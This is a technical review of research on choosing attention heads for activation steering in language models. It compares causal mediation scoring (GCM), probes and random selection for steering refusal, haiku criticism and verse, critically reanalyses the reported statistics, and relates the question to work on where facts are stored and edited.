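In the same model, the effects of single neurons measured separately added up to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Part of this gap comes from measuring effects as changes in a ratio. Small effects that add up on a log-odds scale multiply on a ratio scale, so effects that sum to 4.0 could combine to about 54 without any interaction. The rest of the gap suggests that some neurons amplify each other.

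Li, Khargonekar and Shen avoid the assumption by testing heads as a set. They begin with a shortlist and repeatedly add the head that most improves the set as a whole, up to 12 heads. They judge each set by two scores, which they weight equally. With Δ for the original effect of changing the number of Bs, these are

removal = 1 − |Δ after knocking out the set| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − change from patching the set| / |Δ|

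Both scores have a maximum of 1. The patches use average activations and run both from many Bs to few and from few to many. Using both scores guards against choosing sets of heads that merely disrupt the model when knocked out, and sets that can carry the effect although the model doesn't depend on them.

The table compares the sets with others of the same size, chosen by ranking heads by their individual patching effects. Each score is the sum of removal and recovery, so a perfect set would score 2.

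| Order of the symbols | Heads in set | Chosen jointly | Ranked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 1.880 | 1.865 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 1.414 | 1.285 |
| Alternating | 3 | 1.830 | 1.695 |
| Random | about 7 | 1.689 | 1.520 |

Joint selection did slightly better in every case. Some of its advantage comes from the comparison, because the joint search optimised the two scores that the table reports, while the separate ranking used only recovery in one direction. This must explain the small gap in the top row, where each set has just one head, so there is nothing to combine. Joint search also takes more computation.

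In follow-up tests on small pools of heads, between 17% and 31% of the possible additions made a set worse, which is more direct evidence that heads interact. Taking more heads from the top of a ranking can therefore reduce the effect, even when each head helps by itself. These experiments used a small model and an unusual task, so the size of the problem may differ when steering a larger model.

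### From a patch to a steering vector

A head can have a large patching effect and still be a poor place to steer. With one pair of prompts and α = 1, difference-in-means steering is the same as patching, because a_orig + (a_contrast − a_orig) = a_contrast. But in practice, researchers average the difference over many pairs and multiply it by a larger α.

Averaging can remove the part that mattered. For the i-th pair of prompts, let dᵢ be the difference between the head's two activations and uᵢ the gradient. To first order, the two methods change the score on average by

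patching: mean of (uᵢ · dᵢ)

steering: α × (mean of uᵢ) · (mean of dᵢ)

These can differ greatly if the head plays a different role on different prompts. Suppose d is (2, 0) and u is (0.5, 0) on one pair, while d is (−2, 0) and u is (−0.5, 0) on another. Patching raises the score by 1 on both pairs, but the average of d is (0, 0), so there is no vector to steer with.

Patching head B only raises the log-odds of verse from −3 to −2, so prose is still far more likely. If the effect grew in proportion to α, steering this head alone would need an α above 3 to make verse the likelier answer. But a patch uses an activation that the model produced itself, so we can't tell from its score whether the effect keeps growing at three times the strength. Steering several heads at once allows a smaller α, but the combined effect then depends on how the heads interact.

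A patch normally changes activations while the model processes the prompt, whereas ITI adds its vector at every token the model generates. A head that matters for processing the instruction may do nothing useful when the model is generating the fourth line of a poem.

Todd and colleagues narrow this gap by ranking heads with the same averaged activations that make up the vector they later add. A head whose contribution disappears in the average therefore gets a low score before anyone steers with it.

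## How can a head's effect on a long response be measured?

Activation patching needs a score for the output. If the output is one token, the score can be that token's probability. Almost all research on the inner workings of language models has used one-token tasks, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). A verse reply has no single token whose probability could serve as the score, so ranking heads for verse requires another score or a method, such as probing, that doesn't score the output.

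### What a probe detects at the end of a reply

When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used ITI's probes as a baseline, they joined each prompt to its response and recorded every head's activation at the final token, after the poem or paragraph was complete. A head at that position can attend to the line breaks, the rhymes, or the word "verse" in the instruction, so the label is probably easy to predict from many heads that did nothing to make the reply a poem.

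The validation set is also too small to rank those heads. Each task has 50 pairs of prompts. If the probes used every prompt, each with its own response, they had 100 examples, and a 4:1 split leaves 20 for validation. Accuracy could then take only 21 values, five percentage points apart. Qwen1.5-14B, one of the three models in the study, has 1,600 heads, so many of them would have the same score. The smallest selection the researchers steered was the top 1%, which is 16 heads.

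Heads could fill those places by luck alone. A probe with a true accuracy of 90% gets all 20 validation examples right about 12% of the time, so if 400 heads had probes that good, about 49 would have a perfect score. These figures are calculated from the size of the dataset, not reported results. But Cai and colleagues, with twice as many validation examples, found more than 600 heads tied for first place.

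A larger dataset would break the ties and rank the heads more precisely by how well they recognise a finished poem, but it would not solve the main problem.

### Scoring a reply without generating it

A more direct approach is to patch a head, let the model write, and have a person or another model judge the result. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues object that such judgements are costly and give only coarse feedback.

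A rough calculation supports both objections. Patching each of Qwen's 1,600 heads on 50 prompts would produce 80,000 replies, or about ten million tokens at 128 tokens each, and a judge would have to score every reply. Most replies would also be identical to the unpatched ones. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a patch that raises the probability of a verse opening from 5% to 12% doesn't change the text if a prose opening is still more likely. Most heads would therefore score exactly zero, and the ranking would have as many ties as the probes' ranking.

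Changing a head's activation can shift token probabilities without changing the text the model generates. The workshop paper therefore fixes two responses in advance, one with the behaviour and one without, and estimates how changing a head's activation affects the difference between their probabilities. The 2026 preprint develops this into generative causal mediation (GCM). The model doesn't have to generate anything during patching, because a single run over a prompt and a fixed response gives the probability of every token in that response.

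The two prompts in each pair differ in one token.

| Behaviour | Original prompt | Contrasting prompt | Where the prompts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | "Instructions to plant a flower" | "Instructions to plant a bomb" | Written by hand, with different words in each pair |
| Criticising a poem | A haiku the user says they love | The same haiku, which the user says they hate | Haiku from a poetry website |
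| Writing in verse | "Respond in prose", then a question | "Respond in verse", then the same question | GPT-4o's questions with no objective answer |

Each model generates its own responses to the prompts by greedy decoding, and the contrasting responses are about 128 tokens long. A judge model checks in advance that one response shows the behaviour and the other does not. Because the model wrote both responses, the test uses text it would actually produce. It might assign a low probability to someone else's poem, for example, for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

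Write p for the original prompt, r_c for the contrasting response and r_o for the original one. The score of a head is

score = log P(r_c | p, head patched) − log P(r_o | p, head patched)

where "patched" means that the head has its activation from the contrasting prompt. For verse, the score is high if the patch makes the poem likely relative to the paragraph, although the instruction still asks for prose.

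This formula doesn't subtract the unpatched model's difference. That value is the same for every head, so omitting it doesn't change the ranking, but a score of zero doesn't mean that a head has no effect. If the difference is −40 without a patch and −37 with a head patched, the patch has shifted the difference toward verse by 3 on the log scale, yet the head's score is −37. The raw scores therefore don't show which heads promote verse and which do nothing or oppose it, so a researcher who steers the top 10% of heads can't tell from them whether, say, only the top 4% promote verse.

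The attribution version estimates the change, so it keeps the zero point. It also needs only one gradient for the whole sum, however many tokens that covers. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that this version chooses heads about as well as full patching. They could hardly have got this result if their experiments had used the reversed sign in the printed formula, which supports reading the sign as a misprint.

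### Small effects on many tokens

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so GCM can detect effects that are too small to see at any one position.

| Head patched | Added to log-probability | Tokens affected | Total | Reply becomes likelier by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.02 | 128 | 2.56 | 12.9 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |

Head E raises a token's probability from, say, 40% to 40.8%, too small a change to notice at that token. Head F could raise the probability of the opening word from 20% to 54%. In a test that used only the opening word, F's effect on log probability would be 50 times as large as E's. Over the whole reply, however, E's small effects add up to more than twice the effect of F.

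Adding up the effect over many tokens also reduces the influence of noise. Suppose that patching head E moves each token's log-probability up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, for reasons unrelated to verse. This noise hides an effect of 0.02 on one token. Over 128 tokens, the effect grows 128-fold to 2.56, but the noise grows only about 11-fold (the square root of 128) to about 1.1 if it is independent from token to token. Averaging over 50 pairs then cuts the noise to about 0.16. Real noise is unlikely to be fully independent, because one change in the model's state can affect a whole phrase, so the true gain is probably smaller.

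### Where the score can mislead

GCM computes each token's probability given the earlier tokens of the fixed text, even if the patched model would have written different ones. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* calls a similar token-by-token measure local because each term assumes that the model has produced the correct tokens so far.

Later tokens depend heavily on earlier ones. Once the text reads "River without end, time flows silent through", a model is likely to continue in verse even if the instruction asks for prose. Changing the instruction or patching a head then has little further effect. Suppose that switching from the prose prompt to the verse prompt adds 30 to the log-probability of a poem's first eight tokens and 10 to that of the other 120. Three quarters of the effect would come from the opening, so the ranking would mainly find heads that start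 a poem. Those may be good heads to steer, since a reply that starts as a poem tends to stay one. But a head that stops the model from drifting back into prose would rank low, because the fixed text used for the measurement is in verse throughout.

The score may also miss heads that act while the model is writing. Taken literally, the formula replaces a head's activations only on the prompt, where every position has a counterpart in the other prompt. Suppose a head does nothing on the prompt, then attends back to the word "verse" from each line of the reply. The patch doesn't replace the head's activations in the reply, so its measured effect is zero.

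Unequal lengths cause a different problem, because patching a head can then change the score merely by disrupting the model. Suppose patching lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.05. If both responses have 128 tokens, each loses 6.4 and the score stays the same. But if the refusal has 60 tokens and the helpful reply has 128, the refusal loses 3 and the helpful reply loses 6.4, so the score rises by 3.4. This head would rank above head E although it does nothing to produce refusals. Dividing each response's log-probability by its number of tokens would remove this error. Refusals tend to be short. In one of the preprint's samples, the steered model refuses to write a speech in about 75 words, while the unsteered model's speech has more than 200 and breaks off mid-sentence.

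The choice of prompts can also distort the ranking. *Weight Patching* (2026) warns that changing an instruction may change the meaning of the task as well as the behaviour under study. In the refusal pairs, the contrasting response may well mention bombs while the original mentions flowers. A head that only carries the noun from the request would make a text about bombs more likely, so it could rank highly without affecting whether the model refuses. Varying the nouns from pair to pair doesn't help, because the same head would carry those too.

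A control in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of multilingual models, suggests a way to check whether a head signals a harmful request or carries only the noun. In one condition, the study copies an activation from the matching prompt, and in another, it copies one from an unrelated prompt in the set. For refusals, a researcher could patch activations from a request about hacking a bank into the prompt about flowers, then score the refusal about bombs. A head that carries only the noun would lose its advantage, while a head that signals a harmful request should keep most of it.

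The haiku pairs leave unclear which behaviour the heads control. The contrasting response criticises the poem because the user has said they hate it, and agreeing with that user may be just as sycophantic as praising the poem to someone who loves it. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe the mediating variable as the user's opinion. Steering these heads may therefore make the model treat an admirer of the poem as if they disliked it. The model would then point out more faults, but its response would depend no less on what it takes the user to think.

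GCM also requires a small edit to the prompt that reliably switches the behaviour on. Such an edit is easy to find for verse but harder for truthfulness, since telling a model to answer truthfully won't correct a misconception it has learned. The token positions in the two prompts must also line up, which ITI doesn't require. If "verse" were one token and its replacement two, every later position would shift by one.

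Finally, one reference response poorly represents a behaviour that thousands of different texts could show. Even if the model gave each of the 128 tokens a probability of 70%, the whole response would have a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. A patch could make other poems more likely but not this one, or could make this poem's particular words more likely without making the model more likely to write verse. Averaging over 50 questions reduces the second problem, since the poems share a style but few words. Averaging doesn't guarantee that a higher score will change what the model writes. In the earlier example, a rise from −40 to −37 still leaves the paragraph far more probable than the poem.

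Some studies therefore check the generated text as well. *Language Defaults Before Content* measures the log-probability of a reference text and also runs a language detector on the patched model's output. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patches a component only while the model processes the prompt, then uses a program to check whether the generated answer follows the instruction. The paper reports this test for every layer of models in four sizes, on 215 cases in which the outcome had originally flipped.

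A program can check a reply's language or whether it obeys a simple formatting rule, but detecting verse or flattery requires a judge. A researcher could combine the two approaches by using GCM to choose 50 candidate heads, then generating and judging replies for only those heads. With 50 prompts, this takes 2,500 replies instead of 80,000.

### Do short answers point to the same heads?

Much of this effort would be unnecessary if the heads that control a one-token answer also controlled long responses. *Weight Patching* argues that single-token measures are often too narrow for behaviours such as following instructions, because they may not show whether the model has formed and sustained the right internal state. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues leave to future work whether the best places to steer are the same for short and long responses.

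An experiment on models that accept images shows how much the form of the answer can matter. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models a made-up name and two images that shared a pattern, such as small, large, small. They then asked which of two other images deserved the same name. One repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other reused the old objects in a different pattern. The models answered with a single letter, A or B.

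To find which heads influence the choice between A and B, they patched each head of Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, at the position where the model gives its answer, and measured how much the difference between the logits of A and B changed. Then they set the heads with the largest effect to zero and ran the same trials twice, once with a direct answer and once after asking the model to think step by step. The table shows how often the model chose the image with the same pattern.

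| Heads set to zero | Direct answer (%) | Step-by-step answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Strongest head | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| Three strongest heads | 50.0 | 100.0 |

Without the three heads, the model did no better than guessing when it answered directly, but it got every answer right when it worked step by step. Each figure comes from 60 judgements (30 trials, each with the images in both orders), so the true step-by-step accuracy could be a few points below 100%, but not near 50%.

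The three heads are therefore necessary when the model answers directly, but not when it reasons in writing before answering the same question. This is possibly because the model can describe each image in words and then compare the descriptions, so the final letter depends on text it has already written. Minegishi and colleagues don't explain the mechanism. If a researcher had used direct answers to find heads for steering, these three would have seemed ideal, but steering them might have had little effect on a model that reasons in writing first. The experiment doesn't test this, because it removes heads rather than steering them.

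The same study also found that heads identified through a one-letter answer mattered for a longer output. Minegishi and colleagues set the three heads to zero while Gemma-4-26B solved puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a model infers a rule from coloured grids and writes out a new grid row by row, which can take a hundred numbers or more. The share of correct cells fell more than when they removed three random heads, and they found the same with the strongest heads of a larger Gemma model. Such heads may not matter in the same way for prose, where the model can reach the same goal with many wordings.

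*COMPASS* is more directly relevant to steering because its score uses only the first token of an answer, yet the heads it selects lead the model to write short derivations, one of them 108 tokens long. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports a similar effect from patching a single hidden state, the vector in the residual stream at one layer and position. Some patches made Llama-3.1-8B write out its full reasoning, and more than 60% of such cases succeeded when the patched state came from a verb.

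Derivations may be a favourable case, because an opening such as "To find the total" makes the next steps likely. A poem may work the same way after its first line. A critique of a haiku probably doesn't, because a flattering critique and a harsh one can both begin with a compliment and differ only in the faults they list later.

Tests that use short answers can also lead a researcher to the wrong concept. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tests steering vectors after changing which answer label stands for which meaning, as if "acceptable" were A during fitting and B during the test. Steering could favour the old label over the one that now had the right meaning, including when the vectors acted on heads chosen by ITI's procedure. Ranking heads by their effect on the probability of "A" has the same weakness, because it may find heads that promote the letter but have no effect on a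 reply without answer labels.

GCM's score is a sum over tokens, so a researcher could use its existing data to rank the heads by the first token alone, by the first eight, and by all 128, then compare the rankings without running the model again. If the three rankings agreed for verse but not for sycophancy, a quick test on the first token would be enough for behaviours that the opening of a response can trigger, and only the others would need the full response.

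## Do heads chosen by causal mediation steer better?

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared head-selection methods by steering the heads each one chose and counting how often the model's replies showed the intended behaviour. Averaged over every setting they tried, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by activation patching, 34% with those chosen by probes and 27% with random heads. Most of the gap between patching and probes comes from one steering method, and the researchers compared the two only on the prompts they had used to choose the heads.

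### The experiment

The researchers steered models towards the three behaviours described earlier: refusing harmless requests, criticising a haiku that the user loves, and writing in verse. The models are Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B, three open models trained to follow instructions.

The researchers compared five ways to choose heads: activation patching, attribution patching, knockouts, ITI's probes and random selection. For each, they steered the top 1%, 2% and so on up to 10% of heads, as well as the top half and all of them. They tried ten strengths, from 1 to 10, at each of these 12 shares. They generated replies to 50 prompts in each of the 16,200 settings, or 810,000 replies in total.

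A judge model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored each reply for the behaviour on a five-point scale, and for relevance and fluency from 0 to 2. A reply counted as a success only if it got the top mark on all three, so broken text with line breaks shouldn't pass as verse. One human annotator checked a sample of the judge's decisions and agreed with an average of 87% of them, ranging from 82% to 95% depending on what was being judged. Because there was only one annotator, this check doesn't show how much people would disagree with one another. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistake for every method of choosing heads, its errors shrink the differences between the methods but don't reverse their order.

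The success criterion was easier to meet for sycophancy than for the other behaviours. The judge checked whether the steered reply pointed out more flaws than the unsteered one, and a small change in wording can be enough to pass that check. Steering a random 1% of Qwen's heads at the lowest strength succeeded on 22% of the haiku prompts, but never on refusal or verse.

### Three ways to steer

In all three ways of steering, the researchers edited the heads' activations on the prompt, with a separate vector for each token position. ITI steers during generation, so the study's probe baseline uses ITI's way of choosing heads but not its way of steering them.

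Let m_o be a head's average activation on the original prompts, such as those that ask for prose, and m_c its average on the contrasting prompts, such as those that ask for verse. Difference-in-means steering adds α(m_c − m_o) to the head's activation, a. Mean steering discards the head's own activation and replaces it with a multiple of the contrasting average:

a_new = αm_c

The third way is representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which learns an edit by training. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts two small matrices, R and W, and a vector, b, to make the contrasting response more likely on the original prompt. The edit is

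a_new = a + Rᵀ(Wa + b − Ra)

Here Ra gives the activation's values along a few learned directions, Wa + b gives the target values, and Rᵀ converts the difference back into a change to the activation. Suppose a head's activation is (3, 1), R picks out only the first number, and training has set the target for that number to 5. The edit then gives (5, 1). Sankaranarayanan and colleagues took a steering vector from the trained module and scaled it to a standard length because this improved ReFT's results, though scaling made the other two methods worse.

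ReFT is supervised because it learns from the responses the model should produce. The other two methods need only the prompts once the heads are chosen.

### What the averages hide

The paper's main comparison averages success over all 120 combinations of strength and share of heads, then over models, behaviours and ways of steering.

| Heads chosen by | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
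| Attribution patching | 0.40 |
| Probes | 0.34 |
| Random selection | 0.27 |
| Knockouts | 0.26 |

In the larger experiment, attribution patching did as well as activation patching, so the gradient estimate, which takes less compute, seems good enough for choosing heads here. Knockouts did no better than random selection, although Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had reported in the abstract of their 2025 workshop paper that all three causal variants consistently beat the baselines.

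Knockouts identify heads that the model depends on, and steering those heads can damage its writing. With mean steering at a strength of 6 or more, steering up to the top 10% of heads chosen by knockouts never made Qwen refuse more than 10% of the time. Heads chosen by activation patching reached 100%. Knockouts still gave the best result of the three causal variants in 6 of the 27 combinations of model, behaviour and steering method.

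Activation patching had a higher average than probes in 18 of those 27 combinations, the same average in three and a lower one in six. These counts, and the averages for each steering method below, are calculated from the table in the preprint's first version.

| Way of steering | Activation patching | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Mean steering | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| ReFT | 0.31 | 0.29 |

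The causal ranking has a clear advantage with difference-in-means steering, but the averages are almost equal with the other two methods. Individual combinations vary far more, as these examples show. The Qwen figures are averages calculated from the paper's full grids of results.

| Model and behaviour | Way of steering | Activation patching | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal | Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
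| OLMo, verse | Difference in means | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| SOLAR, verse | Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen, refusal | Mean steering | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Qwen, verse | Mean steering | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SOLAR, verse | Mean steering | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| SOLAR, sycophancy | Mean steering | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| OLMo, verse | ReFT | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

With mean steering, activation patching and the probes nearly tie on average because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out. In Qwen, activation patching scored 0.30 higher than the probes on refusal and 0.25 lower on verse. The probes therefore choose much better heads for steering Qwen towards verse by overwriting activations.

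Sankaranarayanan and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their first version that GCM "consistently outperforms" probe-based baselines when steering a sparse set of heads. They dropped "consistently" from the revised abstract, and the weaker claim fits these results better.

### Why the choice matters most for the difference in means

Difference-in-means steering shifts a head's output in the direction of the average change that activation patching makes, so ranking heads by patching measures the effect of an edit very close to the one used in steering.

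Mean steering makes a different change once α is above 1. On an original prompt, the head's activation is about m_o on average, so replacing it with αm_c changes it by

αm_c − m_o = α(m_c − m_o) + (α − 1)m_o

The first term is the difference-in-means edit. The second adds more copies of the head's ordinary activation, which is unrelated to the contrast between verse and prose. In the earlier toy example, a head averages (3, 1) on verse prompts and (1, 1) on prose prompts. With α = 5, difference-in-means steering adds (10, 0) to a typical prose activation, while mean steering adds (14, 4).

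The causal score doesn't measure the effect of that second term. A head can score well because its difference matters, yet damage the text when its ordinary output is multiplied by five. This may explain why mean steering sometimes fails abruptly. At a strength of 9, steering the top 8% of Qwen's heads, ranked by activation patching, produced verse on 96% of prompts. Adding the next 1% (16 heads) cut this to 10%.

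ReFT depends less on the choice of heads for another reason. It learns its own direction from the target responses, so it can find a useful direction even in a head where steering with the difference in means has no effect. In OLMo, ReFT produced verse more often with random heads than with heads chosen by activation patching. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues similarly conclude that methods without supervision benefit from a good choice of heads, while supervision makes up for much of a poor choice.

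They base this partly on a count of significant results. For each model and behaviour, they tested whether at least one causal variant significantly beat the probes and whether at least one significantly beat random selection, which gives 18 comparisons for each steering method. At least one variant did so in 94% of the comparisons for difference-in-means steering, 78% for mean steering and 44% for ReFT.

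This criterion favours GCM, which has three chances to win each comparison while the baseline has one. If three variants were no better than a baseline and their results were independent, at least one would pass a 5% significance test about 14% of the time. The real results aren't independent, and the researchers corrected for multiple tests, so 14% is only a rough guide. But the mean steering results show how lenient the criterion is, because the figure there is 78% even though activation patching and probes have nearly the same average.

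### Each method at its best

Anyone who steers a model in practice will tune the strength and the number of heads and keep the best setting. An average over a grid instead measures how well a method works across the whole range, including settings that are far too weak or far too strong.

ReFT's average for OLMo's verse was no higher than 0.45 for any way of choosing heads, but it reached 100% with only 1% of the heads at a strength of 3. The average was probably low because most settings in the grid were too strong for ReFT.

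The next table compares the ways of choosing heads at their best settings in the paper's grids for difference-in-means steering. It gives the highest success rate each one reached at any strength, with at most 5% of the heads and with at most 10%.

| Model and behaviour | Attribution patching, 5% / 10% | Probes, 5% / 10% | Random, 5% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal | 80% / 94% | 56% / 58% | 68% / 94% |
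| Qwen, sycophancy | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen, verse | 80% / 80% | 36% / 44% | 20% / 98% |
| OLMo, refusal | 86% / 94% | 88% / 94% | 48% / 90% |
| OLMo, sycophancy | 92% / 96% | 78% / 96% | 80% / 94% |
| OLMo, verse | 62% / 94% | 12% / 24% | 2% / 34% |

Heads chosen by the causal ranking still steer much better than heads chosen by probes for verse in both models and for refusal in Qwen, so averaging over the grid didn't create that advantage. But for refusal in OLMo and sycophancy in both models, heads chosen by probes match those chosen by attribution patching once up to 10% of the heads can be used.

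The comparison with random heads changes more. With up to 10% of the heads steered, random selection matches attribution patching on Qwen's refusals and beats it on Qwen's verse. Some of this is luck. The success rates for random heads rise and fall as the share increases, which suggests that the researchers drew a new random set for each share, so the best result comes from the luckiest of ten draws. Even so, steering a random 6% of Qwen's heads produced verse on 98% of prompts, so many different sets of heads can evidently produce verse in this model if the steering is strong enough.

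Choosing heads by causal mediation lets steering succeed with fewer heads and at lower strengths. Steering 5% of Qwen's heads at a strength of 5 produced refusals on 80% of prompts when the heads were chosen by activation patching, 36% when they were chosen by probes and 8% when they were chosen at random. This is useful because a smaller edit should leave more of the model's behaviour unchanged, and a method that works over a wide range of settings needs less tuning.

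The causal sets' advantage at low strengths may, however, come from a larger total push. The strength α multiplies the raw difference in means, so the same α moves a head further if its average activations on the two kinds of prompt are further apart, and heads with large differences may also tend to get high patching scores. Matching the sets by the size of the vector they add to the residual stream would show how much of the advantage comes from the choice of heads.

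The range of strengths tested also affects the average. In Qwen, success with random heads on verse was still rising at a strength of 10 for several shares. Extending the grid to 20 could have raised the average for random selection, and stopping at 5 would have lowered it.

### How much the significance tests prove

For their main statistical test, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues paired the results of two selection methods, matched by model, behaviour, way of steering, strength and share of heads, which gave 3,240 pairs. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences within pairs tend to favour one method. The p-value for activation patching against probes was about 2 × 10⁻⁴³.

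The evidence is much weaker than that number suggests, because the test treats the pairs as independent. All the pairs for a behaviour use the same 50 prompts. Neighbouring settings also steer almost the same heads, since the top 5% contains the top 4%. And 270 of the pairs steer every head, so both sides of the comparison apply the same edit.

A cruder test treats each of the 27 combinations of model, behaviour and way of steering as one result. Activation patching wins 18 of the 24 that weren't ties. A method with an even chance of winning each would do at least this well about 1.1% of the time. That figure is too optimistic because the three ways of steering share each ranking of heads, so the results aren't independent. The result is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence comes from only nine pairings of a model with a behaviour.

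The experiments also use the same 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour to rank the heads, compute the vectors and test the steering. This probably raises the success rates of every method, including random selection, because the vectors fit the prompts they are tested on. It may help the causal ranking more, because GCM ranks heads by how much they make particular responses more likely on these prompts, while a probe learns only to tell the two classes apart.

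### Did the probes get a fair test?

Probe-chosen heads sometimes did worse than random ones. On Qwen's refusals, for example, their best result with up to 10% of the heads was 58%, compared with 94% for random heads. A ranking with no information about steering should do about as well as random heads, so the probes probably favored the wrong part of the model.

One possible explanation is tied scores, which are likely when the validation set is small. If the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, the selected heads may have come mainly from a few neighbouring layers, while random heads are spread over the whole model.

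A mismatch in token positions may matter more. The probes read each head at the end of the finished response, but the steering acted on the prompt. GCM avoids this mismatch because it patches the prompt too.

The experiment therefore changes both whether the ranking is causal and which tokens it uses. Probes trained on the prompt's tokens would show how much each change contributes. They might not do much better, since a head can encode the word "verse" without affecting the reply. But without that test, we can't rule out that some of GCM's lead comes from measuring heads at the right positions rather than from intervening on them.

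The results for difference-in-means steering show that ITI's usual procedure can choose poor heads when applied to long responses. They are weaker evidence against other ways of using probes.

### Success on new prompts

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tested steering on prompts from other datasets. They used difference-in-means steering with the causal variant and settings that had worked best for each model and behaviour. They drew 100 prompts for each test and repeated this with three random seeds, giving 300 replies.

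| Behaviour | New prompts | Best success on the original 50 prompts | Success on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset | 64–96% | 40–80% |
| Sycophancy | Experts stating an opinion | 100% | 10–30% |
| Verse | Creative writing prompts from Reddit | 94–96% | 20–80% |

Each range spans the three models. Some drop was to be expected, because the figures for the original prompts come from the best of many settings, but the fall in sycophancy is too large for that to be the main reason.

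If the sycophancy vectors encode a dislike of the haiku, they would be little help when the user is an expert with an opinion about research. The judge's question may also fit the new prompts poorly, because replies score higher when they point out more flaws, and a model could disagree with an expert without listing any.

Using a separate vector for each token position could also hurt steering. In the haiku prompts, the words "I love this haiku" come at the end of a fixed template. In a prompt with a different structure, a vector computed for one of those positions may be applied to an unrelated word. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but using one vector for all positions would be a simple check.

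On the new prompts, the researchers compared steering GCM's best heads only with steering all the heads, not with steering heads chosen by probes. So these results show that causally chosen heads can steer a model beyond the examples used to find them, but not that they do so better than probe-chosen heads. A ranking that fits the original prompts less closely could lose less of its effectiveness when the prompts change.

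### Evidence from other studies

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison. The closest related result is from *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), which chooses units smaller than attention heads to steer in Google's open model Gemma2-9B. Steering scored 83.96 with units chosen by "activation momentum", the paper's own measure, which it links to the units' causal effect on the output. It scored 83.12 with units whose activations differed most between the two classes, and 79.08 with random units.

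Selection clearly helped in that experiment, but a rule based only on observed activation differences achieved about five sixths of the improvement over random units, and the causal measure added 0.84 points. This doesn't contradict the GCM results, because the rule isn't a probe and the units aren't heads, but it suggests that the benefit of a causal ranking over a good observational one can be small.

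*Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) also treats steering as a mediation problem. It trains a steering vector together with a mask that selects which of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream to change, instead of ranking components before steering. On power-seeking, wealth-seeking and hallucination, the masked vectors kept 97–100% of the effect of a vector trained without a mask while changing only 10–30% of the numbers.

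This supports the idea that steering a small part of an activation can be enough to change a behaviour. But training chooses the location and the direction together, so we can't tell from this result whether mediation scores would pick better locations than probes. As with ReFT, training on examples of the desired output can partly replace a ranking of heads.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, criticise earlier work on steering for reporting results mainly on a few models. The GCM study tested three, all between 10 and 14 billion parameters, and the comparison between probes and patching varies even among these. With difference-in-means steering on refusal, heads chosen by probes averaged 0.20 in Qwen, against 0.46 for activation patching. In OLMo, they averaged 0.58, slightly above attribution patching's 0.55.

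## Does steering need a choice of heads at all?

Choosing heads is worth the effort only if steering the chosen heads works better, or does less damage, than steering every head. ITI worked better when it steered only its top heads than when it steered all of them. But Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on the haiku prompts by steering a random 3% of heads, so for some behaviours the choice may hardly matter.

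### Rewriting facts away from where the model stores them

Research on facts had already raised this doubt. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether finding where a model stores a fact helps researchers choose where to rewrite it. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows:

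1. Run the prompt normally and store the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the stored MLP outputs at one token in a few adjacent layers, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

If the probability recovers to about 46%, the tracing effect is 0.5, because half of the loss has returned.

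Hase and colleagues then rewrote the facts with ROME, a method that makes a small change to the weights of one MLP. An edit might make the model complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden". They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited them at nine layers, and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

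Tracing hardly predicted where editing would work. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures overstate the case a little, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the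 model has stored at another.

### What carries over to steering

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where a fact passes through the model, which need not be the best place to change it. The same could be true of attention heads. A head may carry the instruction "in verse" on ordinary prompts, while steering a different head works just as well.

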